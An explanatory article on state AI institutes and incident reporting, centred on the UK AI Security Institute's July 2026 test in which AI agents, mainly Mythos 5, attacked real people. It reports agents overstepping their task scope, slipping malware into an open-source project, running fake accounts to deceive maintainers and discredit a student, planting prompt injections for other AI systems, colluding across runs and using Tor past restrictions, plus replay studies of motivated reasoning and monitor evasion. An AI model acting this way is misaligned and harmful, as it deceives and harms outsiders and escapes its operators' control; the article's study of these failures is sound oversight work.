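# State AI security institutes and the reporting of incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions

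## State AI institutes, AI agents and incident reports

State AI institutes are government bodies that study and test the most capable artificial intelligence models, often before their public release. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada, Singapore, Australia and others have since set up similar bodies. Much of their testing examines how a model could help someone with bad intentions, such as a criminal planning a cyberattack. A different problem became prominent in the summer of 2026, when the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and then the British institute itself, disclosed that AI models under test had acted against real people or companies without being told to. The rules for reporting such incidents are new, partial or missing, unlike the settled rules for aircraft crashes, which determine who must report a crash, who investigates it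 and what the public learns. The organisation that ran the AI test has often decided for itself what to disclose and to whom.

### Agents and unsanctioned actions

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to work through many steps on its own. A person, called the operator, gives the model a written task. The model writes out some reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, and then a command. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next command. This loop may repeat hundreds of times in a single run, which is one complete attempt at a test task.

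An operator sets an AI agent's goal and leaves most of the method open. This makes agents useful, but it also lets them act in ways the operator would not approve of. Suppose a manager asks an agent to finish a report by noon, and the figures are in a colleague's locked folder. The agent could get them by asking the colleague, guessing the password, or sending the colleague a fake message from the IT desk. The manager would approve only of asking, but probably never said so, because a human assistant would not need to be told. An unsanctioned action is an action by an agent outside the scope its operator set or intended, whether or not anyone expressly forbade it. The security writer Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The comparison is fair, because the genie in stories also grants wishes by means the wisher would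 have refused.

Unsanctioned actions by AI agents differ from misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm deliberately. The usual remedies for misuse are to block the request, close the account and perhaps call the police. When an agent takes an unsanctioned action, there may be nobody who wanted the harm, and the operator can be as surprised as the victim. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) treats this as a shift in risk from members of the public who abuse released models towards capable agents that exceed what their operators authorised in research or other privileged settings.

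An agent exceeding its instructions also differs from an ordinary software failure. A bug is a fault in the code, and an engineer can usually reproduce it and find the line responsible. When an agent guesses a password, every step has worked, and the same agent may take an innocent route on the next run, so one clean run proves little. In *Cyber security*, Miller draws this contrast from experience at his company, HelmGuard, which began monitoring its own agents and found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and pulled in outside software without approval. One had also tried to fetch secrets from the firm's live systems, but the firm's defences stopped it. This is a vendor's anecdote and doesn't measure how common such behaviour is. The misbehaviour lay 50 to 100 steps deep in a task, where Miller thinks nobody would have noticed it without monitoring. That matters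 for reporting because the operator's own log is often the only full record of what an agent did.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had started work that April. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the change to January 2025, but the official record, the UK government's *AI Safety Institute* entry, shows the old name ending on 14 February. Kyle said that the institute's work would stay the same, but the announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan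 for Change*, described that work more narrowly. It said the institute would leave aside bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

The institute, or AISI, belonged to that department until the summer of 2026, when the government broke the department up. AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet first published on 22 July 2026. The move came six days before AISI detected the incident in its own tests.

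The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a state AI institute. Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's total backing at £360 million, compared with about US$10 million for the American counterpart in 2026. In October the British government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

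Funding does not guarantee AISI access to the models, which belong to private companies, most of them American. AISI tests them before release under voluntary agreements, and in autumn 2026 that access proved insecure. According to press reports in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The extent of the lapse in access is disputed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes a block by the Trump administration on all testers outside the United States, while The Indian Express' *UK given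 access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss. Narayan acknowledged that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI has no statutory power to compel evidence, inspect a company or fine one. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* notes that it doesn't approve or ban models either. Accounts differ on how much the companies show it. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information on how developers train the leading models, whereas AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if the companies choose what to share. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates a government amendment on AI incidents to 19 October 2026.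 The amendment may eventually give ministers some legal power over the companies, but the bill containing it had not become law at the start of December.

### Why testers switch off safeguards

Developers usually release their models with filters, such as a cyber classifier that detects and blocks dangerous cyber requests or actions. Companies let AISI work with these filters off because, if a filtered model fails a hacking test, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter got in the way. Attackers can also get past filters, so a government that wants to know the worst a model could do tests it without them. The New York Times reported that AISI's red team, the staff who play the attacker, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in the spring of 2026.

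Most such tests take place in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. Some testers connect the sandbox to the real internet. The AI Security Institute says it did so because the agent needs to download tools, and because a capable human attacker would also have internet access, so a test without it would understate the danger.

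The filter that spoils the measurement might also stop an agent from attacking an outsider. A sandbox with an open connection protects the tester's own network but does little to protect anyone else's. AISI accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and has conceded that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough, as its July 2026 incident showed. Testers can also give an agent limited access, by restricting which addresses it may reach and monitoring the traffic as it happens, instead of leaving the connection fully open or cutting it off.

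Testing without safeguards has continued. In early December 2026, The Jakarta Post reported, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. One of the models, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours. AISI calls the result a lower bound on what the models can do. But the network had no human defenders, which must have made the attack easier than one on a guarded company, so it is hard to tell whether the result overstates or understates what the models could do in the real world.

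### The American, European and Australian bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory standards agency. It tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to demand evidence or impose fines. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand information from makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2026, advises the government and existing regulators and has no enforcement powers of its own.

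When officials hear that a developer's agents have broken into a system, those in London can ask the developer for the logs, while those in Brussels can require the developer to provide information where the EU AI Act applies.

### Four jobs

Oversight of AI involves at least four jobs, and an organisation that is good at one may be badly placed to do another. Public discussion tends to treat them as a single task that a government either does or neglects.

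Evaluating a model means finding out what it can do and how it behaves, and under voluntary agreements this depends on the developer's goodwill. Receiving incident reports means collecting accounts from many organisations in a form that allows comparison, and noticing when incidents resemble each other. Investigating an incident means establishing what happened and why, which requires access to records that the people under investigation may prefer not to share, and independence from anyone whose conduct might have been a cause. Enforcing rules means deciding whether somebody broke the law and imposing a penalty if they did, with a right of reply and appeal.

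The jobs also conflict. People are less willing to report their mistakes to an office that can fine them. An evaluator that relies on a company for access to its next model has a reason to treat that company's accidents leniently.

Aviation dealt with this by dividing the work among separate bodies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and enforces the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can demand evidence, but it can only recommend changes, to which the Department of Transportation must reply. Pilots and controllers report smaller mishaps confidentially to the space agency NASA, which has collected these reports since 1976 because it has no power to punish pilots. Britain also separates its Air Accidents Investigation Branch from the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. The international rules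 for accident investigation, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, make prevention the sole aim and leave blame to others.

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show why accident investigators are kept separate from the regulator. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and in September 2019 the NTSB told it that the safety assessments behind the certification had not properly accounted for how pilots respond when several alarms go off at once. If the investigators had worked for the FAA, they would have been judging their own agency's work.

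The comparison with aviation has limits. A crash is hard to hide, and the law requires airliners to carry recorders that investigators can recover, whereas evidence that an agent exceeded its instructions may sit unread on a company's servers. The technical knowledge is also concentrated among developers. Aviation may still offer a model for handling this second problem, since the NTSB routinely brings manufacturers into investigations for their expertise but keeps them out of the final analysis.

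AISI was built for evaluation, and no British law obliges developers to send it incident reports. In July 2026, however, agents exceeded their instructions in AISI's own test, which made it both operator and investigator. It announced plans for a third-party review, meaning an investigation by a body that neither built the model nor ran the test. Developers have mostly faced the same conflict of roles. Some have also carried out a retrospective review, in which the company searches its own stored records of past runs for unsanctioned actions missed at the time.

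### Incidents, near misses and who hears of them

The term "AI incident" has no single agreed definition. In the broad sense that fits these cases, it is an event in which an AI system causes harm or an agent's unsanctioned action creates a real risk of harm. Legal terms are narrower. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act is an event whose harm triggers a duty to report, and a "critical safety incident" under California's law on the most advanced models is an event that a developer must report.

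A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Examples include the HelmGuard agent's attempt to get the firm's secrets and the malicious code that one of AISI's agents submitted to a public software project, where a human maintainer rejected it. Under Annex 13, similarly, an accident and a serious incident may differ only in their outcome. If luck or one alert volunteer prevented the harm, the near miss offers nearly the same lesson as a disaster, but a reporting duty that applies only after harm occurs will not cover it. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised in October only to look at how near misses might be identified and reported to the authorities.

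Notification means telling particular parties about an incident so that they can act, such as a regulator, the model's developer or the person whose account an agent attacked. Public disclosure means publishing an account of the incident so that other testers can check their own systems and outsiders can judge the explanation. The order can matter. Before the AI Security Institute published its account, it notified GitHub, the code-sharing platform where its agents had been active, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and alert the users they had dealt with. Publishing first could have led readers to look for malicious files that were still in place. A developer can do one without the other, for example by notifying a regulator but not the public, or by publishing a frank blog post without telling a victim.

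## The AI Security Institute's own incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents under test at AISI tried to deceive and attack real people on the open internet, although nobody had asked them to. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, recorded it as incident INC-2026-07-28-01, and published an announcement and a technical report on 4 August. AISI ran the test, investigated the incident, and remains the main source of public information about it.

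### The test

AISI tested seven AI models on a new cyber range and an existing one, in 122 runs in total, to compare the two ranges. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. According to OpenAI (2026), which published its own account because one of its models took part, AISI told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final flag. The instructions identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain what the agents could and could not do with their internet connection.

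AISI had left that connection open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. It intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but this limit existed mainly in the staff's intentions and partly in the wording of the task. No technical control enforced it, so when an agent tried to connect to GitHub, it succeeded.

The AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the remaining nine runs must all have involved Mythos 5.

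| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

On these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one run out of 35. These rates are a poor guide to how either model would behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online. AISI also gave some agents a faulty version of the task, and its announcement does not show how those runs were divided among the models.

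Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and the rest were related to it. AISI has said explicitly that they were not 19 separate incidents. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted AISI's phrase "19 distinct instances of unsanctioned action" in its summary of the case, and a reader who saw only that phrase could easily assume there were 19 victims. One could accurately describe the same events as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions, so any comparison with another organisation's total depends on which of these that organisation counted.

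### What the agents did

The most serious sequence began when a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for words connected with the setting of its task and found an open-source project unrelated to the test. It apparently mistook the project for part of the exercise and tried to slip malicious code into it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker corrupts something the target relies on and waits for the target to install it. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but the agent had to persuade a human maintainer to accept it.

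The software blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the technical report's diagram of what followed over 34.5 hours. The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted its code as a fix for a crash. It wrote to both of the project's maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account, posing as an unconnected person, to say that the code looked clean. A summary of the model's reasoning shows it planning to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account so that the comment would look independent. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and considered starting again under a new identity.

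The deception failed because people were suspicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters report, identifies the project as myNetwork and the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir warned the maintainer, and the agent used its second account to try to discredit him. AISI's announcement, which names neither Demir nor the project, credits a maintainer who refused to approve the code and a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. According to the diagram, the agent briefly had access to that environment during the test. It would probably have had access to an ordinary laptop if the member of the public had opened the code on one.

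AISI singled out four kinds of behaviour, of which the attempted supply-chain attack was the most serious. Two of the others had the same aim. The agent sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It also planted hidden instructions where other automated AI systems might read them, a technique called prompt injection. This works because an AI model takes in everything as text and may mistake a sentence in a document for a command from its operator. In one case the agent left a fake message for the next AI system, claiming that a reviewer had already approved its code.

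The fourth behaviour was cooperation between agents in different runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Similarly, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub access token, a kind of password, that another developer's agent had left in public view. That agent was presumably Mythos 5, since no other developer's model had gone out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol used the token to look for signs that a machine inside the range was contacting GitHub, and it also registered accounts with outside network services.

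AISI's sandboxing kept the agents away from its own systems, but they could still leave material for one another on the open internet. This also makes the test results less reliable, because when an agent builds on what another agent left behind, its result no longer shows what its model can do alone.

GPT-5.6 Sol's other unsanctioned action was much milder. The model exposed a server in its test environment to the public internet, and the server held attack code meant for the range. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI knows of no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. AISI still counted the action as unsanctioned because it used real outside services to put attack code on the public internet, which the task did not require. The total of 19 therefore includes both this failed attempt and a campaign of lies against named people.

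AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect. This seems right if harm means only stolen data or broken systems. But two maintainers received deceptive messages from an invented person, and a stranger publicly contradicted a student who had correctly identified malware. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. AISI also wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

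### From the alert to publication

On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Without those restrictions, the agent might have sent everything over an ordinary connection, which the monitoring might not have flagged.

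The testing team began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. It had ended every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert.

Narayan, the AI minister, defended the institute's handling of the incident after it disclosed it in August. "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly," he told The Indian Express. This fairly describes the hour after the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days before the alert, on Saturday 25 July. The agent's replies to Demir show that it was still running when he gave his warning, so an outsider had recognised the malware before AISI shut the agent down. He had no obvious way to tell the operator because the agent was using invented identities.

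Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. The American law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI carried out the clean-up with GitHub before publication, including suspending the agent's account. The firm advises companies to check now whether they could reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, passwords and outside contacts after such an event, since many may lack AISI's monitoring and its procedures for telling third parties.

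AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before publication. The delay may not have done any damage, because AISI had already stopped the runs. But a developer usually supplies its models to several testers, and an early warning lets it ask the others to check their set-ups. This mattered to OpenAI at the time because on 29 July Irregular, a private testing company, had told it of a separate incident in which a misconfigured test let OpenAI models reach the internet and break into a real website. On 4 August OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing, including how testers and developers agree on scope, when to stop a test, and how to notify each other of incidents. It promised "clearer" notification and escalation processes, which suggests that the existing ones were not clear enough.

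Anthropic, whose model carried out most of the activity, thanked AISI for its "leadership on this incident" in a statement to Reuters and called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. Mint quoted the statement in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the UK on cyber defence. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded to the summer's incidents by calling for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset. He warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough." Whitehouse did not name AISI, but AISI had relied on after-the-fact detection in July.

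AISI also started reviewing its past evaluations, which was necessary because of how it found the July activity. If an unusual kind of traffic revealed the agent, earlier agents could have contacted outsiders over an ordinary connection without AISI noticing.

### What AISI blames, and what it admits

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent used deception to get the flag and finish its task. No one had told it to deceive anybody. AISI also lists conditions that made the deception more likely or harder to catch, most of which were AISI's own doing.

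In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more inventive and more transgressive solutions. But the mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI's announcement does not give the number of runs in either group, so an outside reader cannot work out how much the faulty instructions contributed.

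AISI deliberately left the connection open to make its cyber ranges more realistic. It already used fine-grained controls on network traffic in all its other evaluations. The agents with the least restricted internet access were therefore the ones it had told to hack something, with their developers' filters turned off. In making this exception, AISI was still relying on the risk judgment it had made for weaker models.

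No person or program was monitoring the runs for this kind of behaviour as they happened. The alert came from general security monitoring, which looks for unusual traffic leaving the institute's systems. A monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the agent when it started writing to strangers.

AISI also gave no explicit instruction against using the internet in this way or against manipulating people. It explained that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people want. AISI should have included an explicit ban, which would have taken little effort, but a ban might not have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later simulations at AISI, Mythos 5 sometimes continued the attack even when its notes included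 an instruction not to.

AISI wrote that the extent and severity of the behaviour were beyond what it had anticipated, and that may well be true of the elaborate deception. But the list of posts on its blog shows that on 21 July, four days before the test began, it reported cheating by AI models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is a much smaller matter than lying to a stranger. Still, AISI should have expected some agents to use the open internet to look for ways around the intended problem.

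Willison was harsher. He was most surprised that AISI had run the agents "without any form of network sandboxing at all", and thought that with the filters also off, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". AISI would answer that it did use a sandbox, and that no agent tried to break out of it or attack the institute's systems. This is true, but the sandbox protected AISI, and Willison was concerned about everyone else.

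His criticism is a better explanation of how the attacks were possible than of why they happened. AISI describes the same permissive conditions for the whole evaluation, yet five of the seven models completed 44 runs with no recorded unsanctioned actions. Some of those models may have been less capable or less persistent, but Mythos 5 took 17 such actions, so something about it must also have contributed. AISI said in August that it could not be certain when, or how far, the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people.

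Most of the failings that AISI could have prevented were therefore ordinary ones for an organisation that runs dangerous tests: a mistake in the instructions, a connection wider than the task needed, no live monitoring, and a risk judgment that nobody had updated. AISI could not have removed the agent's willingness to deceive, which came from the model, but it could have limited how far the deception reached.

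### Who checks the institute?

AISI chose the test conditions, searched the records, decided which actions counted as unsanctioned, judged whether they had caused harm, identified the causes and wrote the public account. People would not believe an airline that did all this after a crash, however honest its staff. People tend to question their own decisions more gently than an outsider would, and this is a greater worry than the possibility that AISI hid something.

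AISI's main reply is how much it published. The technical report includes a timeline of the worst sequence and summaries of the model's reasoning, and the announcement contains several admissions that an organisation bent on protecting itself would have left out. AISI volunteered, for example, that it had failed to revisit a risk judgment in time. Outside accounts also support important parts of the story. OpenAI described the instructions and its own model's two actions, and the press found the student who had raised the alarm.

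In its announcement, AISI wrote that it had "identified this behaviour through our own procedures". This is accurate about the Tor alert but omits that an outsider had already spotted the malware. AISI also described the episode as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", brought to light in a controlled evaluation, although the test was designed to compare two cyber ranges and a general alarm revealed the behaviour. AISI discloses these facts, but an independent investigator would probably have presented them differently.

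Anthropic has since provided a partial check. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, describe an arrangement that let a small number of researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. Anthropic then published its own analysis. The two organisations' agreement is more valuable because their interests are partly opposed. AISI has a reason to stress how badly the model behaved, and Anthropic to stress how loosely AISI ran the test. But AISI also needs access to Anthropic's next model, and Anthropic benefits from a respected government tester, so neither has much to gain from embarrassing the other.

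The stronger reply was to be a review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and analyses incidents. In August, AISI announced that it intended to work with METR and that the two were still settling the scope. In the autumn, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" so that METR could do its review, so the review was still to come. It does not seem to have appeared since. In mid-November, AISI's blog listed the institute's own study of the model, dated 23 October, but nothing from METR.

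More than three months is not long for a serious investigation, and the review's scope matters more than its date. METR could use the transcripts, which record what the agents did, to check AISI's count of 19, look for actions that AISI missed and reach its own view of the model. It would also need internal messages, risk assessments and interviews with staff to establish who at AISI approved the open connection, whether anyone objected, and why the findings on cheating did not lead to a change in the set-up. If the review covers only the transcripts, AISI's account of its own decisions, where it has the most at stake, will still not have been independently checked.

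### New safeguards and the return to testing

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, announced the end of the first phase of repairs and said the institute could resume "most" of its evaluation activity that week. The NCSC had supported the work. AISI said it had made the three changes it had committed to in August, but described them as part of a longer programme.

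The change to internet access is the most important. In August AISI promised to build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges and to require a justification for giving an agent internet access, instead of allowing it by default. This would probably have prevented most of what happened in July, whatever the agent's reasoning, because an agent that cannot reach GitHub or send email cannot deceive anyone through them. The ranges will lose some of the realism for which AISI had left the connection open, but that seems worthwhile for a government body whose experiments can affect outsiders.

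AISI also introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an evaluation's scope. This closes the gap that left the July agents unmonitored for three days, but Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model that reasons its way to the conclusion that its targets are simulated may also mislead a monitor that relies on its reasoning. They cite Anthropic's analysis of an incident in its own tests, in which the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's mistaken reasoning justified its actions. A block on outgoing traffic avoids this problem because it works the same way whatever the model writes.

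The remaining change is to how AISI designs its tests. It now wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and to limit in advance how far such an attempt could go. Because the July instructions were faulty, AISI also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. In October it announced that it had also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. The way it made those decisions before was arguably the root cause of the incident.

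Some of AISI's work on dangerous behaviour continued during the pause. On 28 September, before the announcement that testing would resume, it published results, obtained entirely in simulation, on unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

AISI has also resumed demanding cyber tests with the safeguards off, including the simulated company network that two OpenAI models solved in the results of 1 December. AISI disclosed that this network also contained a mistake, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported it. A misconfigured router let the model pose as a machine inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones, which made the task easier than AISI had intended.

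## Why the agent acted: the institute's follow-up experiments

AISI's repairs limit what an agent can reach, but they do not explain why Mythos 5 spent a day and a half deceiving strangers. In August the institute could not say how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. If it had mistaken a stranger's project for part of the exercise, it would need clearer instructions and better-marked boundaries. Those would help much less if it would have gone ahead even knowing the project was real.

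On 23 October 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why the agent acted as it did. Both organisations had the original transcripts and restarted the model from the middle of its attack to see what it would do. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the blog post that accompanied AISI's study, treats the attack partly as a failure of the model's alignment.

### How to replay an incident

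Unlike air crash investigators, people investigating an AI agent can come close to rerunning the incident with one detail changed. A model does not learn while it works, and its only memory of a task is the text it has been given. Anyone with the model and the transcript can therefore recreate the situation it was in, change a fact and see what it does next. They need to repeat this many times, because the same model may respond differently to the same text.

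Long tasks offer a convenient place to make the change. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the record of a task grows too long, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary, which engineers call compaction.

Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code to the maintainer's project. They edited the summary, restarted the model from it and let it run for up to 50 turns. Instead of running the agent's commands, they had Anthropic's model Opus 5, with no internet access, write a plausible result for each one, drawing on the original transcripts where it could. They then counted how often the agent continued the attack. In parallel trials, they gave the agent the same summary but asked it a direct question, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

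AISI had to edit the summary before it could start the experiments. Mythos 5's own notes called the people it was targeting "personas" and described parts of the real world as simulated. AISI replaced these words with neutral ones in every version, so even the baseline was more truthful than the notes the agent had used in July.

The researchers then wrote 16 clarifications to add to the notes. They explained, among other things, that one target's account had existed long before the exercise, that the agent had found the accounts only through a keyword match, that the accounts' owners were not authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. Another clarification was that nothing in the practice network used the project's software, so even a successful attack would not lead to the flag. AISI tested each model with 0 to 16 clarifications, in steps of two, and ran 25 replays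 at each of the nine levels, or 225 per model.

In this count, "continuing the attack" included preparing a harmful action against the maintainer, as well as attempting or completing one. Opus 5 also did the classifying, although it was one of the models being tested, so any blind spot it shares with related models could have affected both the simulated world and the scoring.

### What Mythos 5 did and what it answered

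The clarifications did not change Mythos 5's behaviour. With all 16 in its notes, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The sample is small, but this result would be unlikely if the true rate of continuing were much below 86 per cent.

It took about four clarifications, on average, before Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. From that point up to 16 clarifications, the model usually gave the right answer when asked but still attacked when left to work, even though it had the same notes in both cases.

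Mythos 5 may not have considered the matter until it was asked directly. A driver who is late for work can state the speed limit correctly when a passenger asks, yet may not have thought about it for the past ten miles. Mythos 5's correct answer shows that it had the information and could draw the conclusion from it, but it may not have done so while attacking. AISI's reading of the chains of thought suggests that it often didn't. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the replays that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

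AISI suspects that Mythos 5's alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. It could not test this without knowing how Anthropic trained the model. Whatever the cause, the gap suggests that interviewing an agent is not a reliable way to assess it.

The researchers then kept the 16 clarifications and added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, which included an instruction to undo what the agent had already done to the maintainers. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12 per cent), though with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Adding a direct order therefore prevented the attack most of the time, which the 16 clarifications alone had failed to do, even though one of them was that the targets were outside the authorised scope.

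These numbers are hard to interpret because the edited notes still contained the agent's ranked list of next steps, most of which concerned the attack. The model was reading a plan and reasons against it in the same document, and in one of the replays where it ignored the order, its reasoning dwelt on the contradiction. AISI also acknowledges that limits on scope would normally come from the operator's instructions, which a model may treat as more authoritative than its own notes. So the experiment may partly measure how strongly Mythos 5 follows a plan it has inherited. That would hardly excuse the model, since long tasks nearly always involve inherited plans, and Opus 5.5 did not attack from the same starting point.

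In AISI's main comparison of seven models, all except Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in circumstances where they had answered that doing so would harm real people. These six included models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct, while the others showed little or no gap.

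Even in the replays that AISI counted as stopping, the models typically left in place whatever the agent had already done to the maintainer, including a public message with hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI assistant. An operator who learns that an agent "stopped" would still need to find out what it had left behind.

### Biased reasoning about whether a target is real

AISI calls the underlying problem motivated reasoning, by which it means wrongly concluding that the current approach is safe and acceptable despite evidence to the contrary. The researchers asked the models whether the maintainer was real and judged 15 kinds of argument in their answers to be clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments per answer than any other model.

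Some of Mythos 5's arguments were poor. In 90 per cent of its answers, it took a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant as a sign of bait planted by the exercise's designers, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 17 per cent, it argued that a legitimate exercise would never authorise an attack on a real outsider, so the maintainer could not be a real outsider. This assumes that the exercise had authorised the attack, which was the point in doubt. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of an artificial world, although that was the actual year.

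All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. AISI takes this one-sidedness as evidence of bias. It adds that a lack of ability can't explain the errors, because Mythos 5 made them more often than less capable Anthropic models. The one-sidedness seems weaker evidence than AISI suggests, because a model that had made an innocent mistake would also defend it with invalid arguments. The maintainer was also real, so a model that said so had valid arguments available and less need for invalid ones.

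A different experiment gives better evidence. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 again after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. To check whether new evidence could explain this change, AISI had Opus 5 read the results of the agent's commands without its reasoning. Opus 5 found that the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, pointed neither way in six, and favoured a link in only one. Mythos 5's answers had moved against most of the evidence and towards beliefs that would justify the work it had already done.

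Anthropic had found something similar in September, when it examined other incidents. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, when separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result out of context, they judged it to come from a real system in 79 per cent of cases. The model was evidently better at telling real systems from simulated ones when it had no task to finish.

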